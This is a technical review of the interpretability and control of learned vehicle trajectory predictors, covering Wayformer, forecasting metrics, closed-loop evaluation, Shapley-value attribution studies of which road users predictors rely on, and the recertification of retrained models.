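# Interpretability and control of vehicle trajectory predictors: learned networks and modular, agent-based designs

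## What a trajectory predictor does, and what it means to understand or control one

A trajectory predictor is the part of an automated vehicle's software that forecasts where nearby road users (cars, cyclists, pedestrians) will go over the next few seconds. It takes in their recent motion and a description of the scene, such as lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and outputs several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. The vehicle plans its own path using these forecasts. Engineers also call the task motion forecasting.

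The oldest predictors are equations of motion. A constant-velocity model assumes a car will continue straight ahead at its current speed, so anyone can check its forecast with a ruler. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models are efficient over short horizons but make little use of longer histories of motion. For complicated traffic, researchers have mostly moved to neural networks that learn patterns from recorded driving, whose forecasts can't be checked that way. Critics say that engineers can neither tell why such a network made a bad forecast nor correct it in a targeted way. Some want to replace it with modular designs whose parts a person can read, including chains of language-model components.

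### Between perception and planning

A trajectory predictor usually runs inside a modular stack, a driving system split into components that pass defined outputs to one another. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of road users with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths. The planner chooses the vehicle's own path, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. (This sense of "control" is separate from a person's control of the predictor.) *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) still describes the current driving stack as a sequence of perception, prediction and planning.

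An automated car is following a cyclist who is nearing a parked van. The cyclist may swing out around the van or stop behind it. If the predictor gives swinging out a probability of 70%, the planner has good reason to keep the car back. If it gives 2%, the planner may start to overtake just as the cyclist swings out.

A single predicted path is not enough because the cyclist's intention is hidden. Wagner (2026), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, points out that physics largely determines the early part of a forecast and that more variations become likely further out. Most predictors also treat each road user separately, which keeps the problem small. Four road users with six possible paths each would have 1,296 joint futures. But when road users are treated separately, two forecasts can each be sensible and still put both road users in the same place at the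 same time.

Some planners guard against bad forecasts by planning for several possible futures at once, and others add a safety filter that stops the vehicle when a road user departs from the forecast. Yadav and Meisen consider both methods effective but say they tend to make the vehicle too cautious in complex traffic.

Public benchmarks specify the task's inputs and outputs. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the Waymo benchmark, in which a model receives 1.1 seconds of history, sampled ten times a second, and must return six paths with confidences for the next 8 seconds. Waymo provides about 487,000 training scenes. Argoverse 2, the other common benchmark, provides 5 seconds of history and requires predictions for the next 6 seconds.

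### Inside a typical predictor

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes a trajectory predictor from Waymo that interpretability researchers have since studied. Newer models outscore it, but its general design is still common. It is a transformer, a network built around an operation called attention, and it predicts the motion of one road user at a time.

The input has four parts. The first is a record of the cyclist's position, velocity, acceleration and bounding box at each past time step. The second is the same record for a fixed number of the closest other road users. The third describes the road as short line segments, each with a type label, and the fourth gives the nearest traffic signals and their states. The software shifts and rotates all of this so that the cyclist is at the origin, facing a standard direction.

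These records differ in length, so a small layer converts each one into a vector of a common size, between 64 and 256 numbers in the published experiments. The layer multiplies the record by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and sets negative results to zero. The model then adds a learned vector to mark order, such as which time step came first.

The encoder then uses attention to update each vector with a weighted blend of all the others, computing the weights from the vectors themselves. The cyclist's vector can then include information about the van. After a few rounds, the result is the scene encoding, the network's summary of the situation. The scene encoding is a hidden state, meaning a vector of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

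Nayakanti and colleagues compared encoders that process the road, traffic lights and road users separately with an encoder that mixes them from the start. They reached top benchmark results with the mixed version and favored it because it needs few assumptions about driving. But mixing makes the network harder to understand, because it no longer has a separate part that handles the traffic lights.

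The decoder then turns the encoding into paths. It starts from K learned vectors, called queries, and each query draws on the scene encoding to become one candidate future. One output layer gives the candidate a score, which becomes its probability. Another gives, for every future time step, an expected position and a spread in each direction. Together the candidates form a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

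$$p(\text{path}\mid\text{scene})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\text{path}\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of candidate $k$, $\mu_k$ is its expected path, and $\Sigma_k$ is its spread. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls this kind of output a de facto standard.

Training is winner-takes-all. For each recorded scene, it adjusts only the candidate closest to what the road user actually did, moving it closer still and raising its probability. According to Wagner, if every candidate learned from every scene, they would tend to collapse into nearly the same path. A side effect is that no query has a fixed meaning. Engineers don't assign "turns left" to query 3, for example, and any specialisation among the queries comes from training.

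For benchmark runs, Wayformer produces 64 candidate paths, and a separate procedure merges them into six. The six paths an engineer sees are therefore a summary of what the network computed.

### How researchers score a forecast

The two standard measures are distances, in metres, between the true path and the best of the K predicted ones. With $y_t$ for the true position at time step $t$ and $\hat y_t^{(k)}$ for the position on predicted path $k$:

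$$\text{minADE}=\min_k\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_t^{(k)}-y_t\rVert\qquad\text{minFDE}=\min_k\lVert\hat y_T^{(k)}-y_T\rVert$$

minADE (minimum average displacement error) averages over the whole path, and minFDE (minimum final displacement error) looks only at the end. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second for three seconds. Predicted path A goes straight but is 1 metre per second too fast. Predicted path B has the right speed but moves the car 4 metres to the left, as if it were changing lanes, then brings it nearly back to its original line by the end.

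| | Error after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| Path B | 4 m | 4 m | 1 m | 3 m |

The minADE is 2 metres, from path A, and the minFDE is 1 metre, from path B, so neither path achieves both figures. Definitions of minADE also vary. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025), which uses the first Argoverse benchmark, picks the path with the smallest final error and reports that path's average error as minADE. By that rule, the minADE here is path B's average error, 3 metres.

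Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the K paths ends close enough to the true endpoint. Argoverse 2 allows an error of up to 2 metres in any direction. Path B ends within that limit, so this forecast is not a miss. Waymo requires a path to end inside a rectangle whose size depends on the time horizon and the road user's initial speed. Under the thresholds that Wagner lists, a 3-second forecast for a car at 10 metres per second may be off by about 0.95 metres sideways and 1.9 metres lengthways. Path B is 1 metre off to the side and path A is 3 metres too far ahead, so the same forecast is a miss under Waymo's rule.

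None of these measures depends on the probabilities or on any path other than the best one, so five of six paths could run through a wall without worsening the score. Argoverse 2 partly corrects for this with a variant that adds $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best path. If the model had given path B a probability of only 10%, its score would have worsened from 1 to 1.81.

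Negative log-likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model placed on what actually happened, so lower is better, and a confident error scores worse than an equally large error from a less confident forecast. If a predicted endpoint is 3 metres off, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction scores about 6.3, and one with a standard deviation of 3 metres scores about 4.5. If the prediction is exactly right, the narrow Gaussian scores about 1.8 and the wide one about 4.0.

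An experiment by Knoche and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of measure. They trained one network with negative log-likelihood, then extracted six paths from its distribution in two ways without changing the weights. Optimising for distance gave a minFDE of 1.03 on the Waymo test set, but only 0.16 on soft mAP, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards confident paths for covering the true endpoint. Optimising for coverage gave 0.50 on soft mAP and a worse minFDE of 1.33. Anyone who explains "the forecast" should therefore specify whether they are explaining the network's distribution or the six paths later extracted from it.

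All of these tests are open-loop, meaning they compare outputs with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle, which changes what happens next. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight predictors in a driving simulator with two different planners. They found no significant correlation between average error on a fixed dataset and driving quality, scored for safety, efficiency and comfort. They attribute most of this mismatch to feedback. A different predictor makes the car behave differently, other road users respond, and the recorded future no longer applies.

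Computing time mattered as well. With the more sophisticated planner running in real time, the constant-velocity model scored 0.753 out of 1, and HiVT, a transformer, scored 0.616. When the simulator gave the planner thirty times as long to think, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753. (Eight models are not many, and predictors have improved since 2023.)

Later results are similar, though not in every detail. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found that better open-loop accuracy does not always lead to better driving, and that in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. They also think it matters that a predictor's forecasts are consistent over time, whereas Tran and colleagues found only a weak link. For planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests that evaluation on recorded data may be useful. Newer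 open-loop scores that count collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress ranked methods much as closed-loop driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only eight methods.

### Two terms with two meanings

Much of the argument over predictors is harder to follow than it needs to be because two of its main terms are ambiguous.

"End-to-end" sometimes describes a predictor that maps past tracks to future tracks with no hand-written steps in between. *SemAgent* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this sense when it says that such models "generally lack interpretability, controllability, and deep task-level understanding". Elsewhere the term describes one network that replaces most of the driving stack. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) uses this second sense and adds that the control module often stays separate.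 A predictor that is end-to-end in the first sense can still be one module of a modular stack, so a criticism of one kind of system does not necessarily apply to the other. An unambiguous name for the second kind is "end-to-end driving network", meaning a network that takes in sensor data and outputs the vehicle's own planned path.

The word "agent" has two meanings. In the forecasting literature it means a road user, such as a pedestrian, vehicle or cyclist (Nayakanti and colleagues use it this way), while in the literature on language models it means a software component with its own role. Zhu and colleagues use both senses when they describe a "feature-extraction agent" that processes data about "neighboring agents". It is safer to say "road user" for the first sense and keep "agent" for the second. An agentic pipeline is then a chain of software components, usually language models, that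 pass results to one another.

### The case against black-box predictors

Suppose that, in the cyclist example, the car did overtake and the cyclist did swing out. In a modular stack, engineers can inspect each component's output. They find that perception located the cyclist and the van correctly, that the predictor gave swinging out a probability of 2%, and that the planner acted reasonably on that number. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that errors are easier to trace in modular systems than in end-to-end driving networks. Abdel Madjid and colleagues make a similar point about training perception and prediction jointly, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused a poor result.

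But we can trace the cause only as far as the predictor, which has a hidden state and many learned weights, up to 20 million in the Wayformer experiments. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) examined a half-size Wayformer in which the scene encoding alone has about 12,000 numbers, and none of them is labeled "parked van". The log can't show whether the van was too far from the lane line, whether the network ignored parked vehicles altogether, or whether cyclists were too rare in the training data.

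Motzkus and colleagues write that this opacity impedes the search for root causes, and that developers currently handle failures by retraining the model on new data. The engineers collect more scenes with cyclists and parked vans, train again, and check whether the score improves. If it does, they still do not know whether retraining removed the cause of the failure or the network only learned something specific to the new scenes. Because the network uses the same weights for every scene, retraining may also change its predictions at a roundabout with no vans. The engineers lack a dependable way to change how the predictor treats cyclists near parked vehicles without affecting its other predictions.

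A reasonable reply is that engineers rely on many parts that nobody can fully explain, provided the tests are good enough. This reply is weaker for predictors because the usual tests average over many scenes, score only the best of six predicted paths, and track driving quality poorly. Better closed-loop testing would make the reply much stronger, though it would still be better at detecting problems than at showing engineers what to change.

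Learned predictors can probably now be controlled to some extent through their internal features, though whether this works reliably is a separate question. Wagner found directions in predictors' hidden states that correspond to features such as speed, and changed forecasts by shifting the hidden states along them. Motzkus and colleagues shifted forecasts towards left turns by strengthening a single learned feature. They also regard this as a security risk, since an attacker who could trigger the feature through the input could change forecasts in the same way.

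### Explanation and control

Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the causal process that produced it. They call it explainable if it supplies an explanation as an extra output. Explainability is much easier to achieve, because the explanation doesn't have to match the process.

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the cyclist will swing out, and an explanation tool highlights the van. This explanation is plausible because a human driver would give the same reason. Removing the van from the input and running the predictor again tests whether it is also faithful. If the forecast stays the same, the van was not the reason, and perhaps a slight bend in the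 lane was. A developer who wrongly believes the van was the reason will stop worrying about whether the predictor responds to vans.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished model, for example by scoring how important each input was to the output. This works on nearly any network, but Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against confusing importance with causation, because importance scores can often change while the prediction stays the same. A built-in explanation is part of the design, as in a decision tree, where the path through the tree is the computation. Built-in explanations have an advantage in faithfulness, but they can still mislead, because the prediction may depend on information that bypasses a component labelled "cyclist intends to pass". Kuznietsov and colleagues also acknowledge that a system made only of transparent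 parts can be too large for an auditor to follow, which matters for any proposal to gain transparency by adding components.

Controllability is the degree to which a person can change a model's output in an intended, predictable way without retraining it. People who ask for it want at least three different things.

Steering changes the predictor's outputs. An operator might shift all forecasts towards slower driving because the vehicle has moved to a town where people drive slowly, which is one way Wagner uses his speed directions. Limiting blocks some outputs, or stops them from doing harm, without changing what causes the predictor to produce them. The planner's safety filter does this, as does the method Wagner uses to compress paths into smooth curves, which keeps the network from forecasting jumps that no vehicle could make. Repairing removes the cause of a fault, so that the predictor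 forecasts the cyclist near the van properly next time and its forecasts elsewhere stay the same. Retraining may achieve a repair, but it counts as control in this sense only if somebody can target it and predict its effects.

A system can be good at one of these and bad at the others. For example, a strict safety filter limits the damage from a forecast nobody understands, and a steering method can turn forecasts left on command without helping to explain why the predictor underrated the cyclist. When a paper describes its predictor as "controllable", it helps to check which of the three the experiment tested.

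Four questions follow for any method or design that promises understanding or control of a predictor.

1. Is the explanation faithful? The evidence has to come from changing something, such as an input or a hidden state, and checking that the forecast changes as the explanation implies. Agreement with human intuition shows only that it is plausible.
2. Does it help a person? Developers want to find faults, passengers need to know how far to trust the vehicle, and regulators and insurers have to assign responsibility after a crash. An explanation can be faithful and useless to all of them, for instance if it consists of thousands of features without names. The best evidence is a person doing some task better with the explanation than without it.
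3. Does intervention work predictably? One striking picture of a forecast bending left is not enough. The change should have the intended size and direction across many scenes, and the experiment should also report what else moved.
4. Was it tested in closed loop? A shifted forecast on recorded data shows that the forecast shifted, and the effect on the driving remains unknown. Closed-loop tests also come in grades. Yadav and Meisen let their model's output move the vehicle but replayed the other road users from recordings, which makes the test repeatable and means that nobody in it brakes, swerves or gives way in response.

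## Which road users a predictor relies on: three attribution studies

Deleting one road user, such as the parked van, and rerunning the predictor can mislead in a scene with thirty road users, because their effects overlap. Suppose two pedestrians are standing in front of a car. If either one is deleted, the car still has to wait for the other, so the forecast should barely change. An engineer who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the car would drive off if both were gone.

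Researchers handle the overlap with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's payout among its players. In trajectory prediction, the target is the road user whose path the model forecasts. The players are its neighbours, the other road users around it, and the payout is the accuracy of the forecast. This kind of scoring is called attribution.

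### How the Shapley value divides the credit

The Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all neighbours, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast's score when the model receives only the neighbours in $S$. The fraction is a weight. If neighbours enter the scene one at a time in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present when $i$ arrives. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score on $i$'s arrival, over every possible order.

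In a hypothetical scene with two neighbours, A and B, the forecast's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) is 20 with no neighbours, 16 with A alone, 21 with B alone and 18 with both.

| | Change if it arrives first | Change if it arrives second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 20 = −4 | 18 − 21 = −3 | −3.5 |
| B | 21 − 20 = +1 | 18 − 16 = +2 | +1.5 |

A is helpful and B is harmful. Their values add up to −2, the whole change from 20 to 18, because Shapley values always sum to the total change. Comparing only the forecasts with and without neighbours would show a modest improvement of 2, but not that the model does best with A alone. The method also handles the two pedestrians. Whichever is added first gets the credit for stopping the car, so on average they share it equally.

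Exact values require one run of the model for every possible group of neighbours. With 24 neighbours that is about 16.8 million runs for a single scene, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

Because $v$ measures accuracy, the result measures whether a neighbour made the forecast better or worse, not whether it changed the forecast. A neighbour that shifts the forecast from one wrong path to an equally wrong one can score zero.

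### 2021: neighbours that hardly counted

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, were the first to apply Shapley values to trajectory predictors. They tested recent models on two datasets of mostly pedestrians and on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. These models represent a scene as a graph, so the researchers could remove a neighbour by cutting its link to the target. They took the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged these values across scenes.

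The neighbours' average score was close to zero, and the target's own past motion accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. The researchers then inserted a random neighbour from another time or scene, and it scored about the same as the real ones. One of the models, Trajectron++, had an average error of 0.49 metres on nuScenes both with and without the neighbours.

The models could learn interactions when the data contained enough of them. On tracking data from professional basketball, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s average error from 4.86 to 6.62, and real players contributed much more to its predictions than random ones. Makansi and colleagues concluded that the standard datasets were poor tests of whether a model can learn interactions. They also warned that an attribution value near zero does not prove that a neighbour had no influence on the target, since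 the model may have failed to learn that influence.

These results apply to the models of their time. More recent predictors rely quite heavily on neighbouring road users, which raises the question of whether they rely on the right ones.

### Deleting the road users that people called irrelevant

Testing whether a predictor relies on the right road users requires first deciding which ones those are. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human judgement to do this for the Waymo validation data. Labellers watched 20-second recordings from Waymo's own car and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in that position "in any way", including any they were unsure about. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. The researchers chose this inclusive rule because they wanted to delete everyone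 else and needed to be confident that the car would have driven the same way without them.

The labellers marked only 13% of road users as causal. These were 28 metres from the car on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be marked causal than cars or pedestrians.

The researchers then deleted road users from the input and measured the absolute change in each scene's minADE. They tested six versions of three predictors, including Wayformer.

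| Road users deleted | Average change in minADE |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Non-causal, but only as many as there are causal | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

Removing all the supposedly irrelevant road users changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the model, which was almost as much as removing all the relevant ones. Most of this change would not show up in a benchmark average, because improvements in some scenes offset losses in others. Wayformer's average minADE rose only from 0.393 to 0.406 metres, while the typical change in a scene was 0.101 metres.

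Deleting the non-causal road users barely changed the error in most scenes, but in a small number the error changed by more than a metre, and in the worst cases by up to eight metres. In one scene, the deletion made some of the predicted paths turn right in the middle of a straight road. In about 43% of scenes, it improved the forecast.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons. The models may have overfitted to coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They may infer where the road is from parked cars instead of the map. The emptied scenes may also be unlike anything in the training data. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also improved its accuracy.

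*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raises a serious objection to *Causal Agents*. Labellers judged road users one at a time, but the test removes all those labelled non-causal at once, and a group can matter even when no single member does. The labels also leave out indirect effects. If the car is behind a queue of five vehicles, labellers were expected to mark only the vehicle directly in front, although braking by the first one would eventually affect the car. It may therefore be reasonable for a forecast to change when the rest of the queue is removed.

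Rahimi and colleagues therefore built a simulated crowd in which they could remove anyone and observe what the target actually did next. Removing more than two "non-causal" neighbours often changed the target's path. For single neighbours, the predictors' errors were roughly ten times smaller for non-causal neighbours than for causal ones. The predictors' main weakness was underestimating the effect of causal neighbours, especially indirect ones. A simulated crowd that follows simple avoidance rules is very different from traffic at a Waymo junction, but the third row of the table above shows a similar pattern, with causal road users mattering nearly three times as much when equal numbers are deleted.

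Treating insensitivity as the goal is also risky, because a model that ignores every neighbour would pass the deletion test perfectly, as Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curb Your Attention*. They built a predictor that first estimates which road users influence which, then blocks information from the rest. At a strict setting that kept 4% of the possible links, deleting non-causal road users changed its error by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR, the transformer they built on. But its ordinary error was also higher, at 0.389 metres against 0.339 for MTR.

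### Helpful and confounding road users

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, combined the two approaches by computing Shapley values for individual neighbours in newer predictors and comparing them with the human labels. They did not use attention weights, which often fail to match measured importance. They tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, MTR and EDA on 20% of the Waymo data, and BeTop, which forecasts two interacting road users jointly, on the full Waymo data. They trained each model from five random seeds, or three for BeTop. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, so copies of a model trained from different seeds share a design and a dataset and differ only by chance.

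A neighbour with a negative value, like A in the worked example, is a "Super Agent" in their terms, and one that makes the forecast worse is a "Confounding Agent". "Helpful" and "confounding" will do here. (In statistics a confounder is a common cause of two things. Jost and colleagues use the word only for a neighbour whose presence lowers accuracy.)

Their insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one at a time, from most to least helpful, scoring the forecast after each. In the worked example, the scores would be 20, 16 and then 18. QEANet's error also fell and then rose. Its minADE over ten predicted paths was 1.116 metres with no neighbours, 0.961 with only the helpful ones and 1.053 with all of them. The rise was smaller on the scenes that QEANet had trained on, a sign that it had overfitted to irrelevant neighbours.

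The other models vary widely. The last column below shows what share of the gain from the helpful neighbours disappears when the remaining neighbours are included.

| Model | No neighbours | Helpful only | All | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 m | 0.961 m | 1.053 m | 59% |
| LAformer | 1.024 m | 0.882 m | 0.948 m | 46% |
| BeTop | 1.221 m | 0.912 m | 0.988 m | 25% |
| EDA | 0.841 m | 0.667 m | 0.673 m | 3% |
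| MTR | 0.893 m | 0.695 m | 0.700 m | 3% |

(The datasets and time horizons differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

Jost and colleagues write that the good and bad contributions nearly cancel out, which describes QEANet well but not MTR and EDA. Those two gain a lot from their neighbours and lose almost nothing to the confounding ones. More training data may partly explain this, since Roelofs and colleagues found that it made a predictor less sensitive to irrelevant road users. It can't fully explain it, because BeTop had the most Waymo data and still lost a quarter of its gain to confounding neighbours.

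The figure of 0.961 metres also needs cautious interpretation, because Jost and colleagues chose the helpful neighbours using the target's actual future movement, which no vehicle can know in advance. Choosing neighbours this way would improve the score even if their effects were random. About half would happen to shift the forecast towards the truth, and keeping only those would also produce a U-shaped curve.

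The method will sometimes label a neighbour confounding even when the model uses it correctly. In the example of the cyclist and the van, a predictor might give swinging out a probability of 10% without the van in its input and 70% with it. The second figure is exactly right if cyclists in this position swing out 70% of the time. When the cyclist does swing out, including the van improves the negative log-likelihood from 2.30 to 0.36. In the other 30% of cases the cyclist stops, including the van worsens the score from 0.11 to 1.20, and the method labels the van confounding. A list of confounding road users in individual scenes therefore mixes the model's mistakes with cases where the target made a less likely choice.

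### Separately trained copies rely on different road users

Comparing the copies avoids that last problem. All five are tested against the same recorded outcome, so if they used the van in the same way, an unlikely choice by the cyclist would make the van look confounding for all five.

For each neighbour, Jost and colleagues counted how many of the five QEANet copies it helped, so a count of zero means it harmed all five. As a control, they first ran a single trained copy five times, with a different random seed each time. Most neighbours were consistently helpful or consistently harmful across these runs, so the measurement is fairly steady.

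The consistency almost disappeared between copies, and the counts closely followed a random baseline. As an illustration, if each of the five copies tossed a fair coin to decide whether a neighbour was helpful, they would all agree about 6% of the time and split three to two more than 60% of the time.

One likely reason that training on the same data gives such different results is that traffic is full of duplicate information. Two cars in the same lane slow down together, and a predictor can learn about the queue from either one. Chance early in training may determine which one it uses, with no visible effect on accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when input features are correlated, no importance ranking can cover every feature while being both faithful to the individual model and stable under retraining. For two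 interchangeable features, retraining reverses their order half the time. The theorem concerns importance across a whole dataset, while Jost and colleagues scored neighbours in single scenes, so it only partly explains the QEANet result. The same pattern appears outside traffic. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes networks trained on course data with five different seeds. The networks performed equally well, but their feature importances varied widely between training seeds and much less between seeds of the explanation method.

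If duplication were the only cause of the disagreement, the disagreement might be harmless while the two cars move together, since either is a good guide to the queue. It matters once they move differently. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of two vehicles that approach a junction together before one turns left. A predictor that has relied on the other vehicle may forecast that both will carry on, and the automated car could then drive into the turning one.

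Jost and colleagues also compared the neighbours that helped MTR's forecasts with the labels from *Causal Agents*. Road users labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to help the forecast, and many made it worse. Those labelled non-causal followed the random baseline, so the researchers conclude that the model can't identify them.

That conclusion seems too strong. The counts record only whether a neighbour helped or harmed, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. In the same study, deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7%, while deleting the non-causal ones changed it by only 12.7%, even though there were more of them. MTR evidently responds much more to the road users that people consider relevant. But this doesn't reliably make it more accurate, and the counts suggest that its copies also differ in this respect.

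### The Conditional Information Bottleneck

As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added a module that limits how much the predictor can learn from its neighbours. It sits after the part of the network that encodes them and replaces their vectors with a compressed version. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-I(Z;Y\mid H)+\beta\,I(Z;C\mid H)$$

where $C$ is the information about the neighbours, $Z$ is the compressed version, $H$ is the target's own motion so far and $Y$ is its future path. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards the module for keeping whatever helps to forecast the path, and the second charges it for everything it keeps. Both are conditional on $H$, so the module gets no reward for passing on something that the target's own motion already reveals. The number $\beta$ sets the price, and the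 researchers tuned it separately for each model. The method needs no human labels.

With the bottleneck, average error fell slightly for three models and rose for two. It fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR, from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, and from 1.053 to 1.042 for QEANet, though copies of QEANet differ by about that much by chance. It rose from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. LAformer did become less sensitive to random noise in the input tracks, which changed its error by about 1% without the bottleneck and about a third as much with it.

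The module was supposed to help by making the predictor more selective about which road users it relies on. QEANet's results don't support this, because its error fell by a similar amount when it received no neighbours. For MTR and EDA, sensitivity to deleting non-causal road users fell (from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR), but so did sensitivity to deleting causal ones (from 61.7% to 58.1%). That looks more like a general drop in sensitivity to other road users than better selection among them. More encouragingly, among the causal road users that helped all five copies of MTR, the average benefit grew from about 0.5 to about 3 on the negative log-likelihood scale. But the number of helpful causal road users didn't rise, and agreement between copies stayed low.

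Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck improves general robustness but doesn't make models better at telling causal from non-causal road users, and they offer it as a starting point. Ahmadi and colleagues had somewhat more success with a separate network for estimating influence. Its links matched the human labels with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.373. Random guessing would score about 0.13 if 13% of road users are causal, so the network does better than chance but is still far from reliable.

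### Limits of the method

Shapley values of this kind can be computed only once the true outcome is known. Engineers can use them to audit a predictor after an event such as a near miss, but the vehicle can't use them to decide which nearby road users to disregard while driving.

A study can drop this requirement by measuring how far a deletion moves the forecast, whether or not the new forecast is better. Roelofs and colleagues did this as a secondary check, comparing the areas that the two sets of paths cover. *What Do They See* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to Alpamayo 1, a driving model that works from camera images. They erased one object at a time, filled the gap with realistic background and measured the shift in the car's own planned path. In 49.3% of cases, the best path moved closer to what the human driver had done. Only about 6% of objects kept the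 same rank across three runs of the same model with different seeds, so other models can't be assumed to be as steady as a single copy of QEANet.

An engineer can't tell from a shift alone whether the model was right to respond. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. That looks absurd, but most cases are harder to judge by eye.

Both kinds of measurement involve deleting road users, which creates scenes that never happened. If a parked car is removed, for example, a cyclist may be left swerving around nothing. The training data probably contains few scenes like that, so the predictor's error may reflect the strangeness of the scene more than any reliance on the parked car. Computing Shapley values makes this worse because it requires forecasts for many partial scenes, some of them almost empty. Makansi and colleagues tested one alternative on the basketball data, replacing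 players with random players from other games instead of removing them, and reached the same conclusions. Traffic, however, doesn't have a fixed number of participants as basketball does.

Some of the mismatch between MTR and the human labels must come from the labels themselves, which are weaker evidence than the word "causal" suggests. Roelofs and colleagues call causality "an inherently subjective label", and 24% of the road users they count as causal got a vote from only one of the five labellers. The labels also apply to a whole 20-second recording, while a test scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so a pedestrian who mattered at the start of the recording may be irrelevant to a forecast made near the end.

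The difference between the QEANet copies holds despite all of these objections, because the researchers used the same recorded outcomes and the same kind of deletions for every copy and needed no human labels to compare them.

### Certifying a retrained predictor

Regulators are starting to demand evidence about how companies manage the safety of automated vehicles. The United Nations adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations take effect in January 2027 and require rigorous testing, audited safety governance and continuous monitoring. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a "safety case", a structured,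 evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

Suppose a safety case includes an attribution study showing that the predictor relies on cyclists ahead and disregards cars parked across the road. The company later retrains the predictor from scratch on the same data. If the new copy behaves like QEANet, its average error will probably be within a centimetre or two of the old one's and it will pass the same accuracy test, but it may rely on quite different road users. The company would have to repeat the attribution study, because the original was evidence only about the old weights.

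This is a problem because developers currently fix failures by retraining, as Motzkus and colleagues observed. Each fix could undo part of the argument that the vehicle is safe without changing any of the main reported metrics. A fix also usually involves new training data, which would add further differences.

A company could run the old and new copies on the same large set of scenes and send an engineer the scenes where their predictions differ most. This requires no true outcomes and only two runs per scene, so it takes much less computation than Shapley values. The company could also average over many copies, as Caraker and colleagues recommend for importance scores. They find that averaging over at least 25 copies brings reversals in the ranking below 1%, though interchangeable features are then reported as tied. But such an average describes the training procedure rather than the one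 copy, or a few at most, that a vehicle on the road carries.

It is still uncertain how much this matters for safety, because all the evidence on predictors here is open-loop. Two copies that rely on different neighbours might still lead a planner to drive in much the same way. Jost and colleagues also compared only independently trained copies. If a company continues training from the certified weights instead of starting again, the new copy may keep more of the original pattern of reliance, which would be fairly easy to test.

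## Reading and steering a network's hidden states: two experiments

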